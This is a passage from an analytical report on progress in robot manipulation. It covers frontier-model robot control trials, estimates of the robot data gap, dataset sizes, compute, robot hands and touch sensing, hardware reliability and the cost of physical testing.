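That study also put Astra in control of eight physical robots, without demonstrations. People supplied written information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes hints about where to grasp. Most trials had a limit of 60 minutes.

| Task on physical robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
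| Folding cloth (one robot arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |
| Moving through rooms and searching (one mobile robot) | 9 of 23 |

These samples are small, but the difference in success rates between picking and plugging is too large to be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate has a lower bound of about 73% for rigid objects and an upper bound of about 28% for plugs.

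In an independent study, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar division. Astra reliably completed basic picking and placing on a physical robot, but its overall success rate without demonstrations was 40%, and it failed some constrained tasks every time. In a simulated test that required careful alignment and combined turning with sliding, it succeeded in 11% of attempts.

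Yu and colleagues' charger results suggest that the missing element was training on demonstrations of the task. With that training, their policy inserted a plug in 9 of 10 attempts, and even a policy with a 2B backbone succeeded 4 times in 10. The comparison with Astra's 0 of 11 is loose because the robots, plugs and rules differed. Still, general knowledge without demonstrations was not enough for insertion on three different robots.

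### Whether frontier models could bypass robot scaling

In August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*. It argued that robotics is only weakly tied to frontier models today. Robot developers mostly use small vision-language models to understand instructions and identify objects, and these models already do this well enough that better ones would change little. But above some threshold of ability, frontier models might control robots directly or greatly improve how robot policies are trained. Robotics could then advance faster than its own scaling laws predict.

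Much of the later evidence fits the first half of this argument. In ScaleVLA, backbones with 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 46% on RoboCasa with 100 demonstrations. Xiaomi likewise found that adding recordings reduced prediction error more than adding parameters did. ScaleVLA's jump at 552 billion parameters could be the start of a threshold effect, but this is uncertain because the model at that size comes from a different family.

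*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for a threshold. Six general models attempted 18 simulated RoboDojo tasks. After its first attempt at a task, a model had up to 17 further rounds, between which it could revise its notes and code but not its parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 task, GPT-6 Sol 7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 11, GPT-6.1 Sol 12, Claude Opus 5.5 13 and Astra 15. The study neither controlled nor measured growth in robot-specific training data between these models, but their developers sold all of them as general-purpose systems.

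Better language skills do not seem to be responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Astra on some programming tests but solved only one task. Across the six models, rankings on spatial reasoning closely matched rankings on first attempts (rank correlation 0.94). Coding rankings were only weakly related to any measure of physical performance (0.37 at most). Six models are too few to settle which ability matters, but the pattern suggests progress in vision and spatial reasoning carries over to robots more readily than progress in programming.

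Li and colleagues counted a task as solved after one success, always with the objects in the same starting arrangement, so fifteen solved tasks do not amount to an 83% success rate. When they froze Astra's notes and code and rearranged the objects, Astra succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts. Some of what it had learned was therefore reusable, and some applied only to the arrangement it had practised on.

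The opposing view is that text and images leave out much of what manipulation requires, namely contact, force and timing. A photograph of a plug in a socket does not show how hard to push or how it feels when a pin catches on the edge. On this view, frontier models will keep getting better at deciding what a robot should do, but someone will still have to record robots or people doing it.

Astra's failures with plugs and in-hand rotation support this view, as does an experiment by Zhou, Hou and colleagues. They gave Astra different kinds of help on five difficult simulated tasks, with 50 attempts for each kind. Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts without help, and showing it frames from a video of a successful attempt did not change that rate. Adding the recorded movements to the frames raised it to 82%. Written instructions alone raised it to 78%, so some of the missing knowledge can be put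 into words.

The case for a lasting barrier is weaker for force. In five simulated contact tasks, Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with cameras alone and in 50% when it also received force readings as text. With the readings, it could, for instance, recognise from a rising force that an HDMI plug was blocked, then pull back and try again. A large part of its difficulty therefore came from missing measurements, which a sensor can supply, rather than from an inability to reason about force. The measurements don't solve the whole problem, since Astra still failed half the time with them.

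Timing is a more serious obstacle for a model that reasons before each movement. In Galbot's longest walking trial, Astra took almost three hours to produce 30 seconds of simulated motion, with 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each. A specialised planner took 0.08 seconds per decision. On a physical humanoid, a single manipulation trial took over an hour, and Astra's reasoning took up about 90% of each run. A robot cannot catch a falling cup at that speed, and its motors have more time to overheat during a slow attempt.

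The cost is high too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of about $1 per million tokens, because about 98% of the tokens are repeated input, which is cheap. Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts with Astra alone used 1.13 billion tokens, which comes to about $23 per attempt and $87 per success. When Astra worked with π0.5, the cost fell to about $12 per attempt and $26 per success. If the cost halved every eight months, as the computing power needed for a given level of language performance has done, it would take about four and a half years to fall a hundredfold.

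These delays come mainly from step-by-step reasoning, not model size. ScaleVLA's 552-billion-parameter backbone processes each set of images once and generates no text, so the policy produces a sequence of movements in about 0.2 seconds on four graphics processors. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, this takes about 0.1 seconds on one. Developers can keep much of a frontier model's knowledge in a policy fast enough for physical work. However, they still need demonstrations to train the action head, so they lose the main advantage of having Astra control the robot itself.

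## Counting the data available for manipulation

Demonstrations for training robot policies are scarce. The best-known estimate of the shortage is the "100,000-year data gap", which Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in August 2025.

### How Goldberg arrived at 100,000 years

In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings at the time covered about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

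The editorial doesn't give a reading speed or the number of hours read per day. It cites a 2024 social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion. Goldberg has also described the count in different ways. In a UC Berkeley News interview that The Robot Report published as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he had counted only text.

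Goldberg's 100,000-year figure is easy to reconstruct approximately. If a person reads 250 words a minute and a token is three-quarters of a word, they read 20,000 tokens an hour. Without sleep, they would read 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. According to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, the biggest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so text alone is enough to produce Goldberg's figure. At eight hours a day, the reader would cover only about 6 trillion tokens in 100,000 years, so the estimate fits round-the-clock reading better. On that basis, the gap is 100,000 × 8,760, or about 876 million hours.

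The result depends heavily on the choice of language model. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which the same reader would finish in 1,700 years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the whole stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens, which would take 1.7 million years to read.

### What reading time leaves out

Reading time depends on how fast people read, which has little to do with how much a network can learn from the material. Robots also take in video at a high rate. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a network turns each frame into 200 tokens, 500,000 hours of recordings contain about 11 trillion tokens, more than half of the 17.5 trillion in the reconstruction. The figure of 200 is close to the 212 tokens per observation that most backbones in Yu and colleagues' experiments passed on. At one frame a second, the recordings contain 0.36 trillion tokens,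 about a fiftieth of the reconstruction's total. When both are measured in hours, the recordings fall short by a factor of 1,750.

None of these ratios is definitive. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so most of the 11 trillion tokens add little information. Text carries more information per token, but it contains almost nothing about how firmly to grip a wet glass.

A pretrained backbone may also make much of the missing data unnecessary. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years describes the training data of a vision-language model, and a VLA starts from such a model, so it needs robot data mainly to learn movement. Nobody knows how much data that takes. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* announcement says that the company trained the model from scratch on half a million hours of its own recordings, so 99% success on a few tasks evidently does not require hundreds of millions of hours.

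Goldberg said in an interview published by The Robot Report that training general-purpose robots is much more complex than training language models and will need much more data. Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report, cites experts who think robots will need billions of hours of video.

People learn physical skills from far less data. Someone awake 16 hours a day has about 117,000 waking hours by age 20. The shortage therefore depends on how today's networks learn, and better learning methods could shrink it without new recordings.

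### The largest datasets

Most academic datasets are smaller than recent company collections. *MV-WAM* (2026), a paper on a robot policy, estimates that Open X-Embodiment, which pools robot recordings from many institutions, has 2,000 hours of data and that AgiBot World has 2,500. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes AgiBot World as more than a million trajectories across 217 tasks. At 2,500 hours, those trajectories average about nine seconds each, so trajectory counts can make a dataset sound larger than it is. DROID, another widely used dataset, has about 95,000 trajectories and 500 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

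The table lists the largest collections, with some smaller ones for comparison. The last column shows how many times each would have to double to reach 876 million hours.

| Date | Dataset | Hours | Method of collection | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 | Robots in many laboratories | 18.7 |
| 2024 | DROID | 500 | Teleoperation | 20.7 |
| Mar 2025 | AgiBot World | 2,500 | Teleoperation | 18.4 |
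| Nov 2025 | Generalist AI, GEN-0 | 270,000 | Wearable devices | 11.7 |
| Dec 2025 | Build AI, Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Head cameras on factory workers | 13.1 |
| Jan 2026 | Robbyant, LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | Teleoperation | 15.4 |
| Apr 2026 | Generalist AI, GEN-1 | over 500,000 | Wearable devices | 10.8 |
| Apr 2026 | Build AI, Egocentric-1M | 1 million | Head cameras on factory workers | 9.8 |
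| Jul 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | 13.1 |
| Aug 2026 | Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 | over 1 million | Egocentric video | 9.8 |
| Nov 2026 | NVIDIA, Human-1M | 1 million (100,000 public) | Egocentric video with hand tracking | 9.8 |

The Build AI figures come from the dataset's own page for *Egocentric-100K* and from a press release by Unidata, a company that sells similar recordings. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced its own total. NVIDIA's figure comes from *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post based on the company's announcement. Nobody outside these companies has audited most of the private collections. Announced totals can also exceed the data available. Lightwheel released a set of 100,000 hours in September 2026, but its page for *EgoStandard* gives only a "planned duration" for 90,000 of those hours.

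The largest collections involve robots the least. The largest teleoperated set in the table, LingBot-VLA's, has 20,000 hours (2.3 years), the largest from wearable devices has over 500,000, and egocentric video has reached a million. Goldberg counted only video combined with a robot's motion commands. By that standard, 876 million hours is about 44,000 times as much as LingBot-VLA has. If an hour of human video counts the same as an hour of robot data, the ratio falls to about 900.

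### How long it would take to close the gap

Half a million hours is under 0.1% of Goldberg's total of 876 million. In November 2025, Generalist AI was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and said the pace was accelerating. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching Goldberg's total would take about 1,700 years. Micro1, an American company that pays people to film their housework, receives over 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 contributors, according to Mediafax. At that rate, reaching the same total would take about 450 years.

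A constant rate of collection is a poor basis for forecasting a young industry. If the total doubled every year from 500,000 hours, the gap would close in about 11 years. If it doubled every six months, the gap would close in under six years. Build AI's collections grew from 10,000 hours in November 2025 to a million in April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. But Generalist's published totals show little sign of exponential growth. They rose from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000 in about five months, roughly what a steady 10,000 hours a week would produce.

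Each doubling also takes as much work as all the recording before it. The last one, from 438 million to 876 million hours, would take 219,000 people a year of full-time work. At $20 an hour, wages for the full 876 million hours would come to about $17.5 billion. That is a large but conceivable sum, and it leaves out equipment, checking and any recordings that turn out to be useless.

### Teleoperation and hand-held grippers

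Teleoperation produces data that match the robot, because the robot itself made every recorded movement. Collection is slow, since eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data and each operator occupies a robot. Construction Physics adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings may be useful for training.

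Wu and colleagues had their operators record 150 attempts at each test task and kept the best 130. The operators had to slow down whenever the robot touched an object and keep the gripper away from surfaces, so a policy that imitates their recordings will probably be slow and cautious too. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also describes teleoperated data as highly redundant and concentrated on a narrow range of tasks and places.

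With a hand-held gripper, people can record manipulation data without a robot. The person picks things up with a device that resembles the robot's gripper, while cameras record the scene and the gripper's path. The device can go wherever people work, and Xiaomi's recordings cover homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. The person can also move at a natural speed. Generalist AI attributes part of GEN-1's speed to this, since its wearable devices captured many tasks done quickly. Generalist AI's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* reports that the company's recordings include about 9,000 variations of gripper and tool.

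But a person's arm can reach positions and make movements that a robot's arm cannot, so the policy still has to adapt to the robot. Xiaomi's second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, of which more than 7,200 came from its own robots. Generalist needed only about an hour of robot data for each task, but it used that hour to train GEN-1 for one task on one robot, whereas Xiaomi wanted a policy that could do many tasks in unfamiliar homes.

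### Egocentric video

Egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing a task, is even cheaper to collect because the person uses their own hands. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, EgoMimic, in which people recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their hands and 135 an hour with a robot. An hour of human video can contain about ten times as many examples as an hour of teleoperation, which is another reason to distrust comparisons in hours.

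In *Ep#102* of the podcast RoboPapers, Paxton (2026) gives two more arguments for such video: it covers the full range of human tasks, and its physics is real. Not all of the largest collections cover that range, however. Build AI filmed factory workers, averaging about seven hours each, so a million hours of its footage may be of little help in training robots for kitchens.

Ordinary video doesn't record force or touch, and objects often hide the fingers. A human hand has no joint torques or motor limits that correspond to a particular robot's. Much of the existing footage also lacks depth and camera position. Unidata, whose own product supplies both, says such footage is usable for little beyond pretraining. NVIDIA's recordings track the head and hands continuously, which makes it easier to convert human movements into a robot's.

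YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, more than a third of the data gap Goldberg estimated. His stronger objection to using it was that recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images would, he argued, remain an unsolved problem for the foreseeable future. Later systems partly avoid this problem by learning from video without measuring finger positions exactly. DYNA-2 learns to predict both the next frame and the next action, and other methods learn a compressed code for the change between frames.

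Some experiments suggest that human recordings can be more useful than the same amount of robot data. In the EgoMimic experiment, two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data produced a better policy than three hours of robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a study in which pretraining on human data sometimes did better than pretraining on the same number of hours of robot data. But in *EgoStudy* (2026), adding egocentric data improved predictions of wrist movement more than predictions of finger movement. More video may therefore help robots reach for things sooner than it helps them with finger movements such as turning a screw.

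Developers mix data from different sources. *EffectWAM* (2026) lists 34 sources with about 25,300 hours of data, almost 10,000 of which are Build AI's factory video. One entry is 10.5 hours of robot operation listed under the name GPT-Astra, so general models may already be doing a little of the teleoperators' work. Many groups reuse the same public datasets, so adding up the sizes of published training collections would count many hours several times.

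### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time and without breaking anything. According to Construction Physics, OpenAI used the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience to teach a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. That is about 114 million hours, more than a hundred times the largest human video collection, and the hand learned only one task. This is the clearest evidence that hours of data alone do not produce a general-purpose robot.

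Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, where contact is fairly simple. Manipulation is harder to simulate because it involves small deformations and friction that changes as surfaces slide. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A policy trained in simulation may learn to rely on such errors and then fail on a physical robot, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

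A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers randomly vary properties they do not know exactly, such as an object's friction, during training so that the real value is likely to fall within the range the policy was trained on. OpenAI did this with the Rubik's Cube because it could not model the physics accurately enough, and kept widening the range as the hand improved. The method helps with unknown values of properties that the simulator includes, but not with effects that it omits, such as the way a particular cloth creases.

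### Robots that record while they work

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and keeping the recordings. Customers then pay for the data collection, and the data come from real objects. Better data improve the robots, which can then take on more work, a cycle often called a data flywheel. Parcel-sorting machines sold by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. If these are round-the-clock years, they total about 193,000 hours, far more than the one year he gave for the largest teleoperated dataset.

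Learned policies alone are usually not enough to get a robot to this stage. Ambi combines them with separate modules for tasks such as motion planning, which engineers can test and repair one at a time. Goldberg calls this approach good old-fashioned engineering. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in when that happens.

Working robots produce repetitive data. A robot that sorts parcels all year records very little that is useful for cutting vegetables, and factories save little of the data from their existing robots, partly because a policy learns almost nothing from welding the same joint again. Construction Physics predicts that working robots will eventually become the largest source of data, but notes that very few AI-controlled robots do real work yet. A fleet of 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 876 million hours in a year, but customers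 will not buy that many general-purpose robots until the robots are already useful.

### Whether data are still the limit

In November 2025, ten weeks after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist AI reported its 270,000 hours of data in its account of GEN-0, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Goldberg restated his view in January 2026 in an interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

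Generalist and Goldberg are partly talking about different things. Generalist had enough recordings to train large models and measure steady improvement, while Goldberg was comparing robotics with language. Generalist's recordings also came from people wearing devices, which Goldberg's one-year figure did not include. Both can be right, but Generalist's heading claims too much. The company says it could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so one pass through all 270,000 hours would take less than five days. A developer with that much computing power could use more data, and Generalist later collected about 230,000 more hours. Xiaomi's researchers inferred from their 20,000-hour scaling test that data volume was the primary bottleneck.

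Generalist also reports that the quality and variety of data mattered more than volume. Lin and colleagues similarly found that new places and objects help far more than extra demonstrations in the same place. The field may therefore have plenty of hours of data on common tasks in ordinary rooms but lack data on the rare situations that make a home difficult. Rintamaki argues in *The One Nine Thesis* that a shortage of teleoperators need not hold the field back, because developers can collect more data from simulation, internet video, egocentric video and working robots in parallel.

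Roboticists also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether any amount of data would be enough. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data will solve robotics and automation, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the exchange in *Science Robotics*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises it.

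Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said physics gives good models of controlled settings, but nobody can write equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where failures can injure people. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park thought that known principles of motion and force could guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured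 combining models with data, and Tedrake conceded that robotics will probably need both.

Later results partly support each side. GEN-1's recoveries resemble those Tedrake described, and the policies that failed when researchers moved objects in LIBERO-PRO are a good example of the sudden failures Kaelbling described. The practical disagreement is mostly about timing. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually surpass traditional engineering, but thinks engineering is the quicker way to get robots into work where they can collect that data.

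### Compute for manipulation models

Chips do not appear to be the main constraint on robot policies, because developers use far less computing power than they could get. Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It estimated training compute for 26 models that their developers had tested on physical manipulation, and fitted a trend to the 14 that ranked among the five largest at their release. In August 2025, this trend was at one-hundredth of the level of the trend for frontier models.

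The estimate includes the compute used to train any pretrained backbone, which raises the figure for robotics. The largest amount Epoch AI found for robot-specific training was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. Grok 4, the largest frontier model in the comparison, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as much. The factor of 100 is uncertain because the upper limit for the manipulation trend is about five times the central estimate. Epoch AI could not estimate compute for many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

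Companies such as Google and NVIDIA build both language models and robot policies. They have the chips to use far more compute on robot policies and could do so if they expected a benefit. The gap in compute therefore suggests that robot policies are limited by a shortage of data. In Xiaomi's scaling test, extra training on too little data made the model's predictions worse, which may explain why companies don't use more compute.

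This inference is reasonable but indirect. Epoch AI based its conclusion about data on conversations with robotics experts and on public commentary, and it names hardware as another possible constraint. Developers may also keep policies small because robots have to react quickly. The comparison ends in August 2025, before the largest collections in the table appeared, so the gap may have changed since.

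If data become plentiful, developers could increase compute quickly by using chips that already exist, a situation Epoch AI calls a compute overhang. In Epoch AI's trend, the compute used to train manipulation models grows about 4.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would take roughly three years at that rate, but a company with enough data could in principle achieve it in a single training run.

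## Hands, sensors and the speed of physical experiments

Even with plentiful data and compute, hardware could hold manipulation back. A hand may be too weak or too fragile for a job, or unable to feel what it is holding. Hardware also slows research, because each physical test takes real time and wears the robot down a little.

### Robot hands compared with human hands

A hand's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. The parallel-jaw gripper, still the most common robot hand, has one, because its two fingers can only open and close. Models of the human hand typically have 20 to 27, depending on how they treat the thumb and wrist.

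Some robot hands now have as many. The British company Shadow Robot's hand has 24, according to *휴머노이드, 춤 추는 시대 끝났다…‘몸체 100배 난도’ 글로벌 손의 전쟁* (곽, 2026), a Korean newspaper article on the competition to build better hands. Counterpoint Research gives 22 for the hands of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus V3. In August 2026, the Beijing company Yue Quan Bionics exhibited a hand with 38. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Global Times, 2026) reports that this hand has a grip strength of 330 newtons, within the 250 to 500 newtons typical of healthy adults, and that its fingertips can return to the same position to within 0.04 mm.

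These are manufacturers' figures for the hand alone, and they don't show whether a policy can use all those joints. A policy has to output one number to move a gripper and 20 or more to move a hand with fingers. Demonstrations are also harder to record, because teleoperators struggle to control each finger separately.

Hands are also difficult to build. Zhou Yong, the founder of the Chinese hand maker LinkerBot, said that a hand must move ten times as precisely as other parts of the body in a tenth of the space. A white paper by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3 put the cost of a 24-joint hand at more than $70,000, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand*. Prices in China are far lower and falling. In September 2026, Unitree introduced a five-fingered hand for 39,900 yuan (about $5,900) that weighs half as much as the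 model it launched in April 2025. But developers have not yet shown that such hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost, according to Wang (2026) in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*. Boston Dynamics chose grippers for its industrial humanoid.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, thinks the missing sense of touch is a more basic problem than the number of joints. When his essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* appeared on 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*), Tesla and Figure, another humanoid maker, were planning to train their robots largely on video of people at work. Brooks argues that this cannot produce human-like dexterity because the video leaves out much of what people use to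 control their hands.

He starts from the fields where learning from raw examples has worked. Speech recognisers cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks reuse the same parameters across a picture, so they recognise a cat equally well in any corner. Language models receive text as tokens. Engineers already knew how to record each of these signals without losing what matters, since people can understand a telephone call, a photograph or a page of writing far from its source. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and play back touch.

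Brooks notes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Other sensors measure the stretch and tension of the muscles. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

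Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because their policies react to what the robot senses now, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs at lower cost within decades. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

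The comparison with speech and images is the weaker part of his case. Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which lack most of the built-in structure he describes and learn it from data instead. His point about recording is harder to dismiss, since more video does not necessarily show how hard people push.

The match experiment supports a more limited conclusion than the one Brooks draws. Without touch in her fingertips, the woman still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, but she took four times as long. That slowdown would still matter greatly to an employer, and a robot without touch sensors has even less sensory information than she had.

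### What robots can do without touch

Researchers can use teleoperation to separate the limits of a robot's hand from the limits of the program controlling it. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. If a person can still do a task through a simple gripper, the gripper is good enough for that task, and a policy that fails with the same equipment must be failing for another reason.

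Wu and colleagues' tests of LingBot-VLA provide such a comparison. Operators steering the grippers had demonstrated all 100 tasks, yet the best policy succeeded in only 17% of its attempts. On these tasks, control therefore limited performance much more than the hands did. The tests cannot show what else a gripper could do, because researchers rarely include tasks that their operators cannot demonstrate. Operators also have a lifetime of experience with objects, which may make up for missing sensations in ways a policy cannot.

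Policies without touch sensors have since done some tasks that seem to require touch. In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), Zhao, Tompson and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a two-armed robot with simple grippers had learned to tie shoelaces from camera images and demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (December 2025) described a policy that turned a key in a lock. The task came from a list of challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, which Brooks had cited as things any eight-year-old can do but humanoids cannot. Holson had estimated that policies trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1–3 cm. Plugging in a charger takes much finer alignment, and Yu and colleagues' policy did it in nine of ten attempts.

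These robots had some information about force. When an arm meets resistance, it stops short of its commanded position, and a policy that receives the joint positions can learn what the shortfall means. Cameras also show a lace tightening or a plug sitting at an angle. In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) mounted a camera on a third arm and trained the policy to move it, which improved success on tasks where the important object was hidden from a fixed camera.

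Robots have succeeded a few times with keys and laces without touch, so such tasks are possible without it, but these successes are little evidence of how a policy would cope with an unfamiliar lock or how quickly it would work. In some tasks the contact is completely hidden from view, such as fastening a button behind a fold of cloth. Rotating an object within the hand is difficult for a similar reason, because the fingers cover the places where they touch it. The experiment in which force readings raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 14% to 50% suggests that touch would make robots considerably more reliable at contact tasks, even those they can sometimes do without it.

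Brooks accepts that robots can fold towels and T-shirts by opening and closing their hands, because they can see how well they have gripped the cloth. The disagreement is about how much manual work resembles folding towels. The later results suggest that more of it does than his essay implies, though developers chose and practised the tasks tested.

### Wear, batteries and reaction time

A sensor or finger that works in a laboratory also has to survive daily use. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial applications. Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, warned that key parts of some humanoids can wear out within weeks under heavy load, as Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten reported.

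Measured times between failures for humanoids are hard to find, but an invented example shows why a robot with more joints would fail more often. Suppose each joint fails at random after an average of 20,000 hours and any failure stops the robot. With n joints, the average time between failures is 20,000/n hours. An industrial arm with seven joints would run for about 2,860 hours, or four months of continuous use. A humanoid with 40 joints would run for 500 hours, or three weeks. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026, counts 28 actuators (the motorised units that move joints) in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its latest hands. With 78 units, the average falls to 256 hours, or less than 11 days. Better parts would raise all these figures, but the hands would still contain most of the units that can fail.

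Touch sensors add to the problem because they sit where the hand rubs against objects. Some of the sensors on Tesla's Optimus robot have malfunctioned, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Information. Tesla plans to put the sensors in a replaceable glove on the next version, so that a faulty sensor can be fixed without replacing the hand.

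Battery life is a more manageable limit. Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery* gives the capacity of the second-generation Optimus as 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Tesla said in 2022 that an earlier prototype used 500 watts when walking briskly, and at that rate the battery would last about 4.6 hours. A robot could cover a full shift by recharging or swapping batteries, and an arm fixed to a workbench can run on mains power.

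The delay between sensing and acting matters most when something goes wrong. An object in free fall drops 20 cm in the 0.2 seconds that Yu and colleagues' largest policy needs to produce its next movements, and 5 cm in the 0.1 seconds needed with their smallest backbone. People automatically tighten their grip on a slipping object after roughly 0.07 seconds, in which time it would fall 2.4 cm.

The motors can respond much faster. McKinsey notes that humanoids often adjust their joints about a thousand times a second. Developers could therefore build a separate grip reflex that tightens the fingers without waiting for the large network. That reflex would need a touch sensor that can detect the slip, so the remaining delay is partly a sensing problem.

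### The pace of physical trials

Physical testing limits how quickly researchers can find out whether any of these changes help. Lin and colleagues' scaling study involved more than 15,000 physical trials. If each trial takes two minutes, one robot needs 500 hours to run 15,000 of them, which is about three weeks of running nonstop or twelve and a half five-day weeks at eight hours a day. If someone spends another minute putting the objects back after each trial, the total rises to 750 hours.

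A developer can run a thousand copies of a language model at once and finish 15,000 two-minute tests in half an hour. The copies are identical and nothing wears out. Ten robots would shorten the three weeks to about two days, but someone has to buy, calibrate and supervise them, and they will not behave identically. The humanoid with 40 joints in the earlier example would break down about once during a 500-hour test. Even without a breakdown, its finger pads and gears would wear during the test, which could make the last policy tested look worse than the first. Choosing the policy for each trial at random, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

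Small improvements take especially long to detect. Suppose a new training method raises success from 90% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,350 attempts with each policy, or 90 robot-hours in total at two minutes per attempt. Few laboratories would devote that much robot time to one modest idea. Roboticists who run 20 trials per policy will mostly notice only large gains, whereas language-model developers can test many modest ideas and keep those that work, so their small gains add up.

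Slow trials also hold back reinforcement learning. A person has to intervene whenever a failed attempt leaves an object on the floor or damages one of the robot's fingers, and resetting can take longer than the practice itself.

### Testing policies in simulators and world models

Researchers try to limit physical trials by doing most of their tests in simulation. The Toyota Research Institute, for example, ran about 26 simulated trials for every physical one in its study of pretrained policies. Simulated tests are useful only if they predict how the policies will perform on a physical robot.

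Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed commands much as the physical one did, and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, without trying to copy every detail of the laboratory. When they ran the same policies in both settings, the simulated and physical results correlated strongly.

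Simulated and physical success rates can be strongly correlated even when the simulated rates are far too low or too high. If three policies succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of physical attempts and in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect, but the simulator underestimates the best policy's success rate by 40 percentage points. A laboratory can use such a simulator to help choose a policy, but not to estimate how often the robot will fail in a factory.

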